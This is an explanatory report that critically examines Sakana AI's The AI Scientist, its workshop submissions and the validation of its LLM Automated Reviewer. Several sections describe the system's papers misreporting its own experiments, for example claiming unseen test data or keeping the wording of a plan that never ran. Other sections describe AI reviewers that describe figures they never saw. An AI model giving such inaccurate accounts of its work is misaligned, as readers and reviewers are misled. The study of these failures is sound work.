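f(W) = (number of photons with tᵢ − t_first < W) / (total number of photons)

Here tᵢ is the arrival time of photon i, and W is a window of about one nanosecond. Eulig counted a run as a failure of this kind if the result held up but the explanation contradicted the agent's data, or if the agent generalized beyond the distances its data supported.

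| Instructions to the agent | Failures, Claude | Failures, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| An open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A five-step procedure that includes challenging the conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The working measure, with an explanation | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background information with a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The three Claude agents that failed on the open question all made the mistake of using the first 20–25% of each event's own duration as the window instead of a fixed time. At 10 meters, the average share of photons in this window was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which looked like a clear difference. The agents concluded that light from electrons has a sharper initial burst.

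With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data give the opposite result, 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. Electrons produced far more photons, so a few late arrivals lengthened the event and put most of the other photons in its first quarter. At 25 meters, where the photon counts were similar, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both particles.

In the runs with false background information, all five Claude agents rejected the false claim because their data contradicted it. But one of them then failed to check its own explanation against its data. It defended its choice of measure by citing a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds in the muons' arrival times, when the data showed 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 meters.

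Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation by using it to predict what happens under a condition the agent did not use to support it, then comparing the prediction with data. This check exposed four of the seven failures, and recalculating the known measure exposed the other three. Eulig designed both checks after identifying the failures, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new cases. The study used one simulation and few runs, which one person classified, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

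The template-free version already saves the kind of data such a check needs. For example, if calibration gets steadily worse with asymmetric label noise, the ECE should be higher with 50% wrong labels than with 40%, but the manuscript's own figure shows it is lower.

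## The 2025 test: three papers sent to human reviewers

In early 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts written by the template-free version of The AI Scientist to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the ICLR conference. One was the label-noise manuscript with the wrong calibration error, and the others were on arithmetic and detecting crop pests. Only the arithmetic paper scored high enough for acceptance.

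### The design of the test

In *Nature*, the team describes the experiment as a kind of Turing test for AI scientists, in which reviewers judge a machine's papers through the same blind process as other papers. The team submitted only to the workshop, with the consent of its organizers and ICLR's leadership.

The University of British Columbia's Behavioral Research Ethics Board also approved the study, because the reviewers were human participants in it. The reviewers knew that a small number of submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. They assessed 43 papers, including the team's three. The team had arranged to withdraw all three whatever the reviewers decided.

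In their April 2025 preprint, Yamada and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what the reviewers knew. They describe the advance notice in two passages, but in a third they write that the reviewers learned of the experiment only after peer review. Perhaps the reviewers received a general warning first and the details later. The *Nature* article mentions only the advance notice.

Telling reviewers that some papers might be AI-generated made the test more ethical but slightly less natural. It may have made them harsher on a missing citation, or led them to suspect that a careless human author's paper was AI-generated. The workshop also had no rebuttal stage, so the system never had to answer reviewers' questions, which it has no way to do.

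### From 161 ideas to three papers

The system first received the workshop's theme and proposed 25 ideas in core machine learning. The workshop also wanted papers on real-world applications, so the team changed the prompt to emphasize fields such as finance, agriculture and public health. This produced another 136 ideas. People chose two ideas from the first batch and one from the second, then chose among the experiments and drafts for each idea. Yamada and colleagues give these numbers in their 2026 supplement:

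| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (arithmetic) | 25, shared with label noise | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

When choosing ideas, people checked that the research question suited the workshop and that current language models could realistically carry out the project. When choosing experiments, they rejected code that crashed and designs that did not test the stated hypothesis. An attempt also had to produce at least one successful node in each of the first two stages of the tree search. Finally, they rejected drafts with formatting faults such as broken citations.

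The April 2025 preprint gives a lower count of about twenty ideas per batch. It also describes one manuscript per run of the system, which is inconsistent with eight experiment attempts and 24 write-ups. The later numbers are more detailed and probably more reliable.

People also supplied the data for the pest paper. The team picked several real-world datasets from Kaggle, a website for datasets and machine-learning competitions, then chose an idea that suited one of them and downloaded the images.

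The selection was not very strict. In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues credit all three chosen papers with "conceptual soundness, experimental rigor, and professional presentation". But in their own reviews of the label-noise and pest papers, in the same supplement, they rate the presentation "poor" and recommend rejection. Either the checks missed many flaws or the other drafts were worse.

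### Did people do part of the research?

One objection is that a system has not automated research from end to end if people must pick out its good papers. A scientist's job includes choosing a question worth pursuing and noticing when an experiment does not test its hypothesis.

The team replies that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the three papers in the same form, along with many others and at a greater total cost. In the 2025 preprint, Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who looks over many students' work and decides which of it is ready to submit. They also say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, not how often it would.

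The AI Scientist wrote the papers, since people chose which drafts to submit but did not edit the code, the results or the text. That choice is still part of the research process, just as a laboratory would submit different papers without a professor to decide which ones to send.

The reply also leaves the success rate open. If each write-up has a probability p of being good enough, and the write-ups are independent, the probability that at least one of n is good enough is

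1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 37 write-ups and p at only 5%, this comes to 85%. The real write-ups were not independent, since they came from three ideas, but the example shows how a system that usually fails can still produce one good paper, which someone then has to find.

Without human selection, the system would also have had to write far more papers. The three chosen ideas took 30 experiment attempts and 37 drafts. At the same rate, all 161 ideas would need about 1,600 attempts and 2,000 drafts. Selection therefore adds human labor to each paper but saves a great deal of computing. It also spares the reviewers, who had only 40 other submissions to read. The team acknowledges that it could have avoided the final selection by sending everything to peer review, but it did not want to do that.

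### The accepted paper

The successful manuscript, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", concerns compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. A child who has learned what the digits and the plus sign mean can work out 3 + 8 without having seen that sum before. Neural networks often do worse on new combinations than on those in their training data.

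The system's hypothesis was that a penalty during training could help. It used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. As described in the paper, the penalty is the average squared change in that state from one symbol to the next:

L_comp = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, T is the number of symbols, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. The network then minimizes

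L_total = L_main + λ · L_comp

where L_main is the ordinary error in its answers and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The system's reasoning was that smaller changes would encourage the network to build up its representation of an expression by adding parts together, which is a simple form of compositionality.

Its original proposal was to use SCAN and COGS, two standard tests of compositional generalization, followed by machine translation and the conversion of questions into formal queries, with "significant improvements" expected. The finished paper uses only short arithmetic expressions such as 3+4 and 7*2, with 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The network outputs a number, and the code counts an answer as correct if it is within 0.5 of the true value.

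The ordinary LSTM reached about 84% accuracy on the test set. Increasing λ reduced the penalty term, as intended, but did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Performance also fell as the expressions used more kinds of operators, with or without the penalty. The system concluded that the penalty might conflict with the main task or measure the wrong kind of compositionality. It presented this as a negative result, which the workshop had asked for.

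### What the reviewers wrote

The three reviewers gave the paper a 6, a 7 and a 6, for an average of 6.33. On the workshop's form, a 6 means "marginally above acceptance threshold" and a 7 means "good paper, accept". The paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions, or around 19th of 43. At a 70% acceptance rate, the cutoff would be around 30th, so the decision was not especially close by the workshop's standards.

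Two reviewers allowed the team to publish their reports, and the third did not respond to the request. The reviewer who gave the 7 found the idea simple and interesting and thought the system had compared its method well against a good baseline. They also wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should encourage compositionality, and suggested testing a transformer as well as an LSTM.

The other published report is much shorter. The reviewer thought the paper fitted the workshop's theme and recommended acceptance, but asked for experiments on other tasks. They rated their confidence at 2, which on the form means the reviewer is "quite likely" to have missed central parts of the paper. Neither of these reviewers mentioned a problem with the data or the code, although the code contained two serious errors.

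### What the code showed

Yamada and colleagues found that the program applies the penalty to the embeddings rather than to the hidden state, the network's running summary. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent individual symbols before the LSTM reads them. The symbol 3 has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the penalty does not make the hidden state change more smoothly. It only pulls the embeddings of neighboring symbols together. The penalty would be smallest if every digit and operator had the same embedding, but then the network could not tell them apart. This might explain why a stronger penalty sometimes reduced accuracy.

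The reviewer who gave the 7 praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden representations and described it as a penalty on the hidden state, which matches the paper's account of the method but not the experiment that was run.

The second problem affects the result itself, because the test set overlapped with the training set. The paper says the 200 test expressions were "not seen during training", but the program drew both sets at random from the same small collection and never removed duplicates. When the team recreated the data ten times, using addition and multiplication, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

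The true overlap was probably close to total. There are 81 ordered pairs of digits from 1 to 9, which gives 162 possible expressions with two operators. The chance that 1,000 random draws all miss a particular expression is

(161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

so the training set would contain nearly all of them. A test set of 200 random draws contains about 115 different expressions, and 115 divided by 200 is 57.5%. The team's figure therefore looks like a count of distinct shared expressions divided by the full size of the test set, repeats included.

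The experiment contains almost no new combinations, so it can hardly measure generalization to them. The 84% accuracy mostly reflects how well the network handles expressions it was trained on. The penalty may be useless, as the paper concludes, but these results don't establish that.

When the team replaced the digits with numbers from 10 to 19, accuracy fell from 100% to 56% for the network with attention and from 85% to zero for the ordinary LSTM. The original task had been too easy to be a good test of either design.

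Smaller errors suggest the system did not read its figures carefully. It wrote that larger embeddings did not consistently improve accuracy, but the figure shows accuracy improving and then leveling off. The graph meant to show the baseline reaching 84% stops at about 40%, probably because it leaves out the later part of training. The introduction also mentions nested expressions, which were not in the dataset.

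Despite these problems, the team called the paper technically solid and scored it 5 by workshop standards ("borderline accept") and 4 by conference standards ("borderline reject"). This assessment seems generous, since the paper is about generalization and its test set repeats its training data.

### The two rejected papers

The label-noise paper had a good question, since many real datasets contain wrong labels. The team thought the datasets were suitable for a workshop. The system's code at first could not produce the two kinds of label noise it had planned to compare, but the system noticed the mistake and fixed it.

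Errors in the writing spoiled the paper. One section is presented as an evaluation of methods for reducing the effects of label noise, but its figure compares the accuracy of two network designs. The paper also draws conclusions about calibration from this figure, which contains no calibration results. The appendix describes an extra experiment on photographs of house numbers but gives no data for it.

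Both published reviews gave the paper a 3, "clear rejection". One reviewer could not find support in the main text for the abstract's claim that label noise makes models overconfident. The other wrote that the paper "is not finished", citing unreadable figures and references that appeared as question marks.

The pest paper fails in a different way, because its experiments do not match its subject. The system took ResNet-18, a common image classifier already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on pictures of crop pests and diseases. It compared five learning rates for ten passes through the data. To imitate conditions on a farm, it changed the brightness and contrast of the test images, blurred them, and rotated or shifted them. It then calculated an "Environmental Robustness Score":

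ERS = accuracy on the altered images / accuracy on the normal images

A ratio like this can make a bad classifier look good. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36% scores 0.9, while one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores only 0.8, though it is twice as accurate on the altered images.

The second half of the paper is about "multi-dataset training", which normally means training one model on several datasets. The system instead trained separate models on satellite images, medical images and small photographs of everyday objects. The paper attributes the medical model's poor results to the difficulty of adapting to pest detection, but the system never trained that model on images of pests.

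The team found that the system had first written a program that trained a single model on all three datasets, with an extra component to help it adapt between them. That program did not run successfully. The system went on with a simpler one that ran without errors, but the paper kept the language of the original plan.

One workshop reviewer gave the pest paper a 3. The reviewer liked the motivation and background but found the experiments unclear, and objected that the model had never been tested on a real farm, even though the paper was about real farms. The team also gave the paper a 3 for a workshop and a 2 for a conference, the same scores it gave the label-noise paper. The team's printed reasons for the soundness, presentation and contribution grades are identical for both papers, so readers can learn little from them about the pest paper in particular.

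### How much one good score proves

The workshop never formally accepted the arithmetic paper. The team withdrew it after the reviews but before the metareview, which would normally settle the decision. The organizers said they would "in all likelihood" have accepted it otherwise. In the abstract of their *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues write that the manuscript "passed the first round of peer review", which is more careful wording than in a figure caption that calls it accepted.

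The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and it welcomed negative results. A main-conference reviewer would probably have asked for harder tasks, more kinds of network and a better reason to expect the penalty to work. The team reviewed the papers itself and concluded that only the arithmetic paper was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference. The Automated Reviewer's assessments matched the team's on all three papers, but only after the team had adjusted its prompt for a workshop.

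Three papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. If each had the workshop's average 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, at least one would get in about 27% of the time. The result is consistent with either rate. People had also picked these three papers as the best they could find among 37 write-ups.

The test does show, more narrowly, that a system built from 2024 language models could turn a workshop's theme into a paper that three reviewers judged worth presenting. No person edited the paper or supplied a template. However, the reviewers judged the idea and the written account, and the most serious faults were in a program they did not discuss.

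### Carl, Zochi and the word "first"

Two other companies made similar announcements at about the same time. AutoScience AI introduced its system Carl as the first to produce academically peer-reviewed research, and Intology AI published a report on a system called Zochi. In their 2026 supplement, Yamada and colleagues argue that neither system was as automated as The AI Scientist.

| | The AI Scientist | Carl | Zochi |
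|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Choosing ideas, experiments and drafts, and preparing one dataset | Writing the related work and editing several sections | Steering experiments and making the final figures |
| Review result, as the team reports it | One of three papers above the workshop's threshold | An average recommendation to reject for each paper | Not given |
| Public code | Yes | No | No |

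The team says that Carl's papers went to a "Tiny Papers" track with much lower standards than an ordinary workshop, and that Intology itself described Zochi's work as a collaboration between people and AI. These claims come from a competitor, and outsiders cannot easily check how much people contributed to either system's work because neither system is publicly available.

Which of the three systems came first depends on what counts as human help. The AI Scientist has a strong claim if people may choose the paper from 37 write-ups but not edit its text. If people may not select the paper either, none of the three would clearly qualify.

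In their 2025 preprint, Yamada and colleagues call the result "the first instance of a fully AI-generated paper" passing peer review, and the team repeats the claim in its 2026 preprint. The *Nature* version instead describes the result as "an example" of such a paper. It also replaces "novel" with "new" in several places, so the change in wording may reflect the journal's style more than any doubt about Carl or Zochi.

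### Withdrawal, watermarks and disclosure

Yamada and colleagues withdrew the papers because they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on rules for it. The papers do not appear on the public forum of OpenReview, the workshop's submission website. The team released them separately, with its own critical notes in the margins, along with the code.

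This was a sensible compromise. Other researchers can study the papers and their mistakes, but the workshop did not publish a flawed result about neural networks as an ordinary paper.

The larger worry is that a system that can write dozens of papers for one workshop could overwhelm volunteer reviewers, and that dishonest researchers could use it to pad their résumés. Yamada and colleagues therefore add watermarks to the system's papers and want authors to disclose AI-generated work. They admit that these measures depend on honest scientists and on institutions that act against dishonest ones. The code's open-source license also lets anyone modify it, so a determined user could remove the watermark.

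Even honest authors would have to decide when to tell reviewers that a paper came from an AI system. Reviewers who know from the start may judge the paper by its origin, while those who learn only afterwards have spent time on a machine's work without agreeing to it. The workshop compromised by warning reviewers in general terms, letting them opt out and hiding which papers were involved. That worked for three papers in a supervised experiment, but it would be less useful at a conference where any submission might be AI-generated.

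Readers also can't tell from disclosure whether the results are right, which is why Luo and colleagues want the logs and code as well. In the arithmetic paper, a reviewer with the code could have found the repeated test data in a function of about twenty lines.

*Nature* accepted the team's article after at least four referees, including Lu Chen, Julian Togelius and Kai Yu, had assessed it. The journal makes the referees' reports available. In the published version, the team acknowledges that the system does not consistently meet even workshop standards, and keeps its description of the arithmetic paper as "a milestone in the centuries-long scientific endeavour".

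## March 2026: the Automated Reviewer and the scaling results

Human reviewers at the workshop evaluated only three of The AI Scientist's papers. To compare a dozen language models, or short searches with long ones, the team needed scores for far more papers than it could ask volunteers to read, so it used the Automated Reviewer. In the 2026 *Nature* article, the team uses those scores to argue that the system writes better papers with newer models and with more computing power.

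### Five reviews and an area chair

The software extracts the text of the finished PDF with PyMuPDF, a Python library. It adds the text and the NeurIPS guidelines to a prompt that asks OpenAI's o4-mini to act as an AI researcher reviewing for "a prestigious ML venue". The model returns a structured review with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, scores and a decision to accept or reject.

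The software makes this request five times with the same model and prompt, so the reviews differ only because the model chooses its words with some randomness. In a sixth call, o4-mini acts as area chair. It receives the five reviews and the guidelines, and is told to be "critical and cautious", find consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. The prompt that Yamada and colleagues print for this step does not include the paper, so the area chair cannot check the text to settle a disagreement.

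The automated reviewers get less information than human reviewers do. Text extraction keeps the captions but loses the images. The system does not search the literature, so it judges novelty from what o4-mini learned in training. It also receives no code or experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues think logs could improve the reviews, but they left the logs out because human reviewers usually judge only the finished paper.

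The 2024 reviewer used GPT-4o instead. It received one example of a review, revised each of its reviews over five rounds, and accepted papers with an overall score of at least 6. It also combined five reviews into one.

### How often human committees agree

An automated reviewer cannot match human decisions perfectly, because people do not agree with each other. In 2021, the NeurIPS organizers measured this disagreement by picking 10% of submissions at random and sending each to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*).

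Yamada and colleagues leave out 118 of the 882 duplicated papers because authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. For the remaining 764, they treat the first committee's decision as the correct answer and the second committee's as a prediction.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

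The second committee's accuracy is the share of papers on which the two agreed:

accuracy = (99 + 462) / 764 = 0.73

This number is less impressive than it looks. Since the first committee rejected 558 of the 764 papers, a second committee that rejected everything would also have scored 0.73. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by calculating the success rate separately for accepted and rejected papers, then averaging the two:

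balanced accuracy = ½ · (99/206 + 462/558) = ½ · (0.481 + 0.828) = 0.654

Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does rejecting every paper. Yamada and colleagues report the human score as 0.66, probably because they calculated it from a random sample of the rejected papers instead of all of them.

A third measure, the F1 score, ignores the papers that both committees rejected:

F1 = 2 · 99 / (2 · 99 + 107 + 96) = 0.49

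It is high only if a reviewer finds most of the good papers without accepting many bad ones.

Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the area chairs of papers on which the committees had disagreed, and 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline, with no real dispute. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Overall, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Whole committees made these decisions after author responses and discussion among reviewers, so the results do not measure the reliability of a single reviewer.

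### What the averages hide

No one has run the same experiment with the Automated Reviewer as the second committee. Yamada and colleagues instead compared its decisions with ICLR's. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose outcomes might have been in o4-mini's training data, and a separate set from 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

| Measure | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
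|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy of rejecting everything | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it rejects.

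The Automated Reviewer has about the same balanced accuracy as the human committee, but it wrongly accepts more papers and wrongly rejects fewer. It accepts five out of six papers that people accepted, but also about half of those they rejected. The human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, and accepted few of those the other committee had rejected.

ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. At its error rates for that year, the Automated Reviewer would have accepted about 62%, and more than half of those would have been papers that people had rejected.

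On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer's plain accuracy was no better than rejecting every paper would achieve. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it applies equally to the human committee. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer beat that baseline by seven percentage points.

Its higher F1 score is harder to interpret, because F1 depends on how many papers in the sample deserve acceptance. If that share is p, a program that accepts everything scores

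F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A program that accepted every paper would have an F1 of 0.52 on the older ICLR papers, about 35% of which had been accepted, and 0.61 on the 2025 sample, where the acceptance rate was 44%. Both scores are higher than the human committee's 0.49. If the committee had made errors at the same rates on the ICLR samples, its F1 would have been about 0.53 and 0.57. The Automated Reviewer would still lead, but by less than in the published figures.

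Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the papers differ, and that this might explain the lead in F1. They had few alternatives, because ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions and the 2021 experiment is the only recent one of its kind.

They also tested the difference in accuracy on samples with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, and found it was not statistically significant before the cutoff (p = 0.319) or after it (p = 0.921). With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is nearly six percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest gap.

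Balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66 after the cutoff, possibly because o4-mini's training data included some of the older decisions. Yamada and colleagues consider any such effect minimal, and the fall is small enough that it could be due to chance.

This validation seems limited to the Automated Reviewer's final decisions, but the scaling results depend on its scores. The team also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one. Apart from rounding, the Automated Reviewer's AUC equals the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, which is what the calculation gives when the input is a yes or no instead of a score.

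The team did compare scores for the 2024 reviewer, using 500 ICLR papers from 2022. The correlation between its score and the average human score was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was lower, at 0.14. Sakana AI describes the 2026 reviewer as "as reliable as human reviewers at providing review scores", which is a stronger claim than a comparison of decisions can support.

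### Adjusting how strict the reviewer is

In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues test alternative models and prompts. These are some of the results:

| Reviewer | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| o4-mini, standard prompt | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini, told to accept when uncertain | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
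| o4-mini, told to reject when uncertain | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini, five reviews combined | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The models differ greatly in how strict they are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly every good paper and three quarters of the bad ones, while GPT-4o rejected almost everything. For o4-mini, adding one instruction could lower the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.18 or raise it to 0.88, depending on the instruction.

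Yamada and colleagues conclude that neither instruction meaningfully improved the reviewer. By balanced accuracy, the cautious instruction was no real improvement, because it reduced false positives but increased false negatives. However, it raised accuracy by nine percentage points and made the reviewer much more like the human committee, with almost the same false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. For a system that produces many weak papers, a reviewer that wrongly accepts 18% of bad papers seems more useful than one that accepts 45%. The team kept the standard prompt and combined five reviews. Its table does not include the cautious instruction with five reviews.

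Combining five reviews was the only technique that improved every measure. Showing the model the figures did not help, and neither example reviews nor self-revision made a consistent difference. The reported F1 score for the version with figures is 0.46, but its error rates imply about 0.64, so the digits are probably transposed.

The final design had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in these tests but 0.69 or 0.66 in the main validation. A drop like this is common when researchers choose the best of many variants, because part of the winner's lead is usually luck. The margins of error in these tests were around ten percentage points, larger than most of the differences between techniques.

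With its standard prompt for a top conference, the Automated Reviewer rated all three workshop papers below the acceptance threshold. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, it passed only the arithmetic paper, as the human reviewers had.

This is the only direct comparison with outside human reviewers on papers by The AI Scientist, and it covers only three papers. A reviewer that passed one of the three at random would pick the right one a third of the time.

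### Newer models get higher scores

For the first scaling result, the team ran The AI Scientist with language models ranging from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 and plotted the papers' scores against each model's release date. Each point is the average score of six papers for the template-free version (two write-ups for each of three ideas) and three papers for the template-based version (one per idea).

Scores rose with the release date. Yamada and colleagues fitted a straight line and measured how well it matched the scores:

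R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = 0.517

Here yᵢ is an observed score, ŷᵢ is the score the line predicts, and ȳ is the average score. The release date therefore accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Papers from recent models scored nearly 4, roughly borderline for a workshop.

According to the article, the probability of seeing such a strong trend by chance is below 0.00001. That is probably too low. The published figure labels 13 points, and an R² of 0.517 over 13 points would give a probability of about 0.006. A value below 0.00001 with the same R² requires at least about 30 points, so the team probably fitted the line to individual papers or reviews. Papers from the same model share a release date and the same strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent evidence about the effect of time.

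Even 0.006 would be reasonably strong evidence that scores rose, but the cause is less clear. One line covers both versions of The AI Scientist, so some of the rise could come from differences between the two systems. With only three ideas per point, a model could also do well because it happened to suit one of them.

### Longer searches get higher scores

For the second result, the team used Claude Sonnet 4 and compared total budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, where each node is one experiment attempt in the search tree. They split each budget equally between the main research stage and the ablation stage.

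The team reused saved nodes from the main research stage instead of running a separate search for every budget. It treated the search as if it had stopped after the first 2, 4 or 8 nodes. The system then chose the best node in that group and ran a new ablation stage with the same number of nodes. This design is sensible because the short searches share their early attempts with the long ones, so a lucky or unlucky start affects all the budgets.

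The average score rose from about 3.2 with the smallest budget to about 4.0 with the largest, or around a quarter of a point each time the budget doubled. The full increase is the difference between "reject" and "borderline reject" on the NeurIPS scale.

The figure labels each average "n = 30", which is the number of reviews, not papers. The team produced six papers for each budget, two for each of three ideas, and ran the Automated Reviewer five times on each paper. Repeated reviews reduce the randomness in a paper's score but provide no new evidence about how good other papers would be.

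The error bars treat the 30 scores as separate samples. In the extreme case where all five scores for a paper are identical, the correct standard error is larger by a factor of

√(30/6) = √5 ≈ 2.2

The correction would be smaller because the real scores must vary somewhat, but it could also be larger because two papers about the same idea are likely to have similar strengths. The rise may well be real, but three ideas are a small sample for estimating its size.

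A longer search makes more attempts, which gives it more chances to find a real improvement but also more chances to get a lucky result. If the results differed only by chance, the best of two attempts would be about 0.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 16 about 1.8. Luo and colleagues found that the system often selects experiments by their test scores, so lucky results can reach the paper, and the reviewer cannot distinguish them from real improvements.

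### Better science or better writing

Yamada and colleagues infer that future versions of The AI Scientist will be "substantially more capable" as models improve and computing gets cheaper. Sakana AI goes further and calls the relation between models and paper quality "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, that term usually means a formula that predicts performance across a very wide range of a measurable quantity, such as the amount of computing used in training. The model comparison instead uses release dates, and the node experiment covers only an eightfold range.

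The inference also depends on higher scores meaning better research. Newer models write more fluently, and a reviewer that reads only the text may give their papers higher scores for that reason. The team validated the reviewer on human-written papers, where good writing and careful experiments often go together. A language model can write a convincing account of a broken experiment, as in the arithmetic paper, so good writing may be much weaker evidence of careful experiments in the papers it generates.

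*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that better wording can raise scores. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in response to an AI review, without running new experiments. Across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

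The rewritten papers used both cautious words such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic words such as "robust" and "strong" more often. The edits that went beyond style mostly added interpretations that the results did not support, so some papers became less accurate even though their scores rose.

The increase of 0.45 is more than half of the 0.8 points that The AI Scientist gained from eight times as many nodes. The two figures come from different papers and reviewers, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong, but they show that a change in writing alone can have an effect of similar size.

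Better writing is more likely to explain the release-date result than the node result. In the node experiment, the team kept the same code model, and nothing in its description suggests that it changed the writing model, so papers from short and long searches should have been about equally fluent. But longer searches may have given the writing model more experiments to report, which could make a paper look more thorough whether or not the experiments were sound.

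Newer models have probably improved more than the prose, because they are much better programmers and failed experiments were the main obstacle in the 2024 runs. A fairer test of the research would use one model to write all the papers and vary only the model that runs the experiments. People could then check the code from the oldest and newest models without knowing which model wrote it.

### Other tests of AI reviewers

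Several studies in 2026 examined AI reviewers unconnected to Sakana AI. These reviewers used different models and prompts, so their error rates do not transfer directly to the Automated Reviewer, but the studies do test some of the assumptions behind it.

**Agreement with people.** In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) collected 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology. Six models each reviewed the papers with five different prompts and gave overall scores from 1 to 5.

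The results depended heavily on the prompt. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with human scores averaged 0.246 across the prompts and reached 0.381 with the best one. Scores from human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.264 with each other. GPT-5.4's average is close to that, but the comparison favors the models because the researchers matched each AI score with the closest human score.

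They also measured how far the AI scores were from the average human score. Giving every paper a 2.5 would have produced an average error of 0.68 points. GPT-5.4's average error was 0.69 even with its best prompt. Only two of the six models beat the constant guess, by 0.02 and 0.03 points. An AI reviewer can therefore put papers in a somewhat sensible order while giving scores no closer to human ones than a fixed number.

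Baumann and colleagues found weaker agreement in their sample from ICLR. AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15, while the AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49. They also found that human scores predicted ICLR's final decisions better than AI scores did, with an AUC of 0.822 compared with 0.710, across 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews. This is partly because the people who made the decisions had access to the human reviews.

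**Inflated scores.** In the same study, GPT's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports the same tendency in both ratings and text. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 94% of reviews by Llama, 42% by Qwen and 32% by GPT (50 reviews each), compared with 23% of 192 human reviews. GPT's reviews also referred to particular figures, tables and equations more often than human reviews did, which makes a review look careful but does not show that its criticisms are correct.

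The Automated Reviewer gives The AI Scientist's papers low scores, so it does not inflate scores in the same obvious way. But its high false positive rate suggests that it is similarly lenient when deciding whether to accept a paper.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models that can process images as well as text. The models missed errors that the researchers had verified, gave inflated scores and even described figures they had not received. The last fault is especially concerning for the Automated Reviewer, which receives only a paper's extracted text. It also has little chance of noticing a mismatch between text and figure like the one in the label-noise paper.

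Having several human reviewers is useful partly because they notice different things. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for AI reviews. AI reviewers also reused stock questions. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews was nearly as common.

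This limits what the Automated Reviewer can gain from five reviews. If the error in each review has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviews have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/5]

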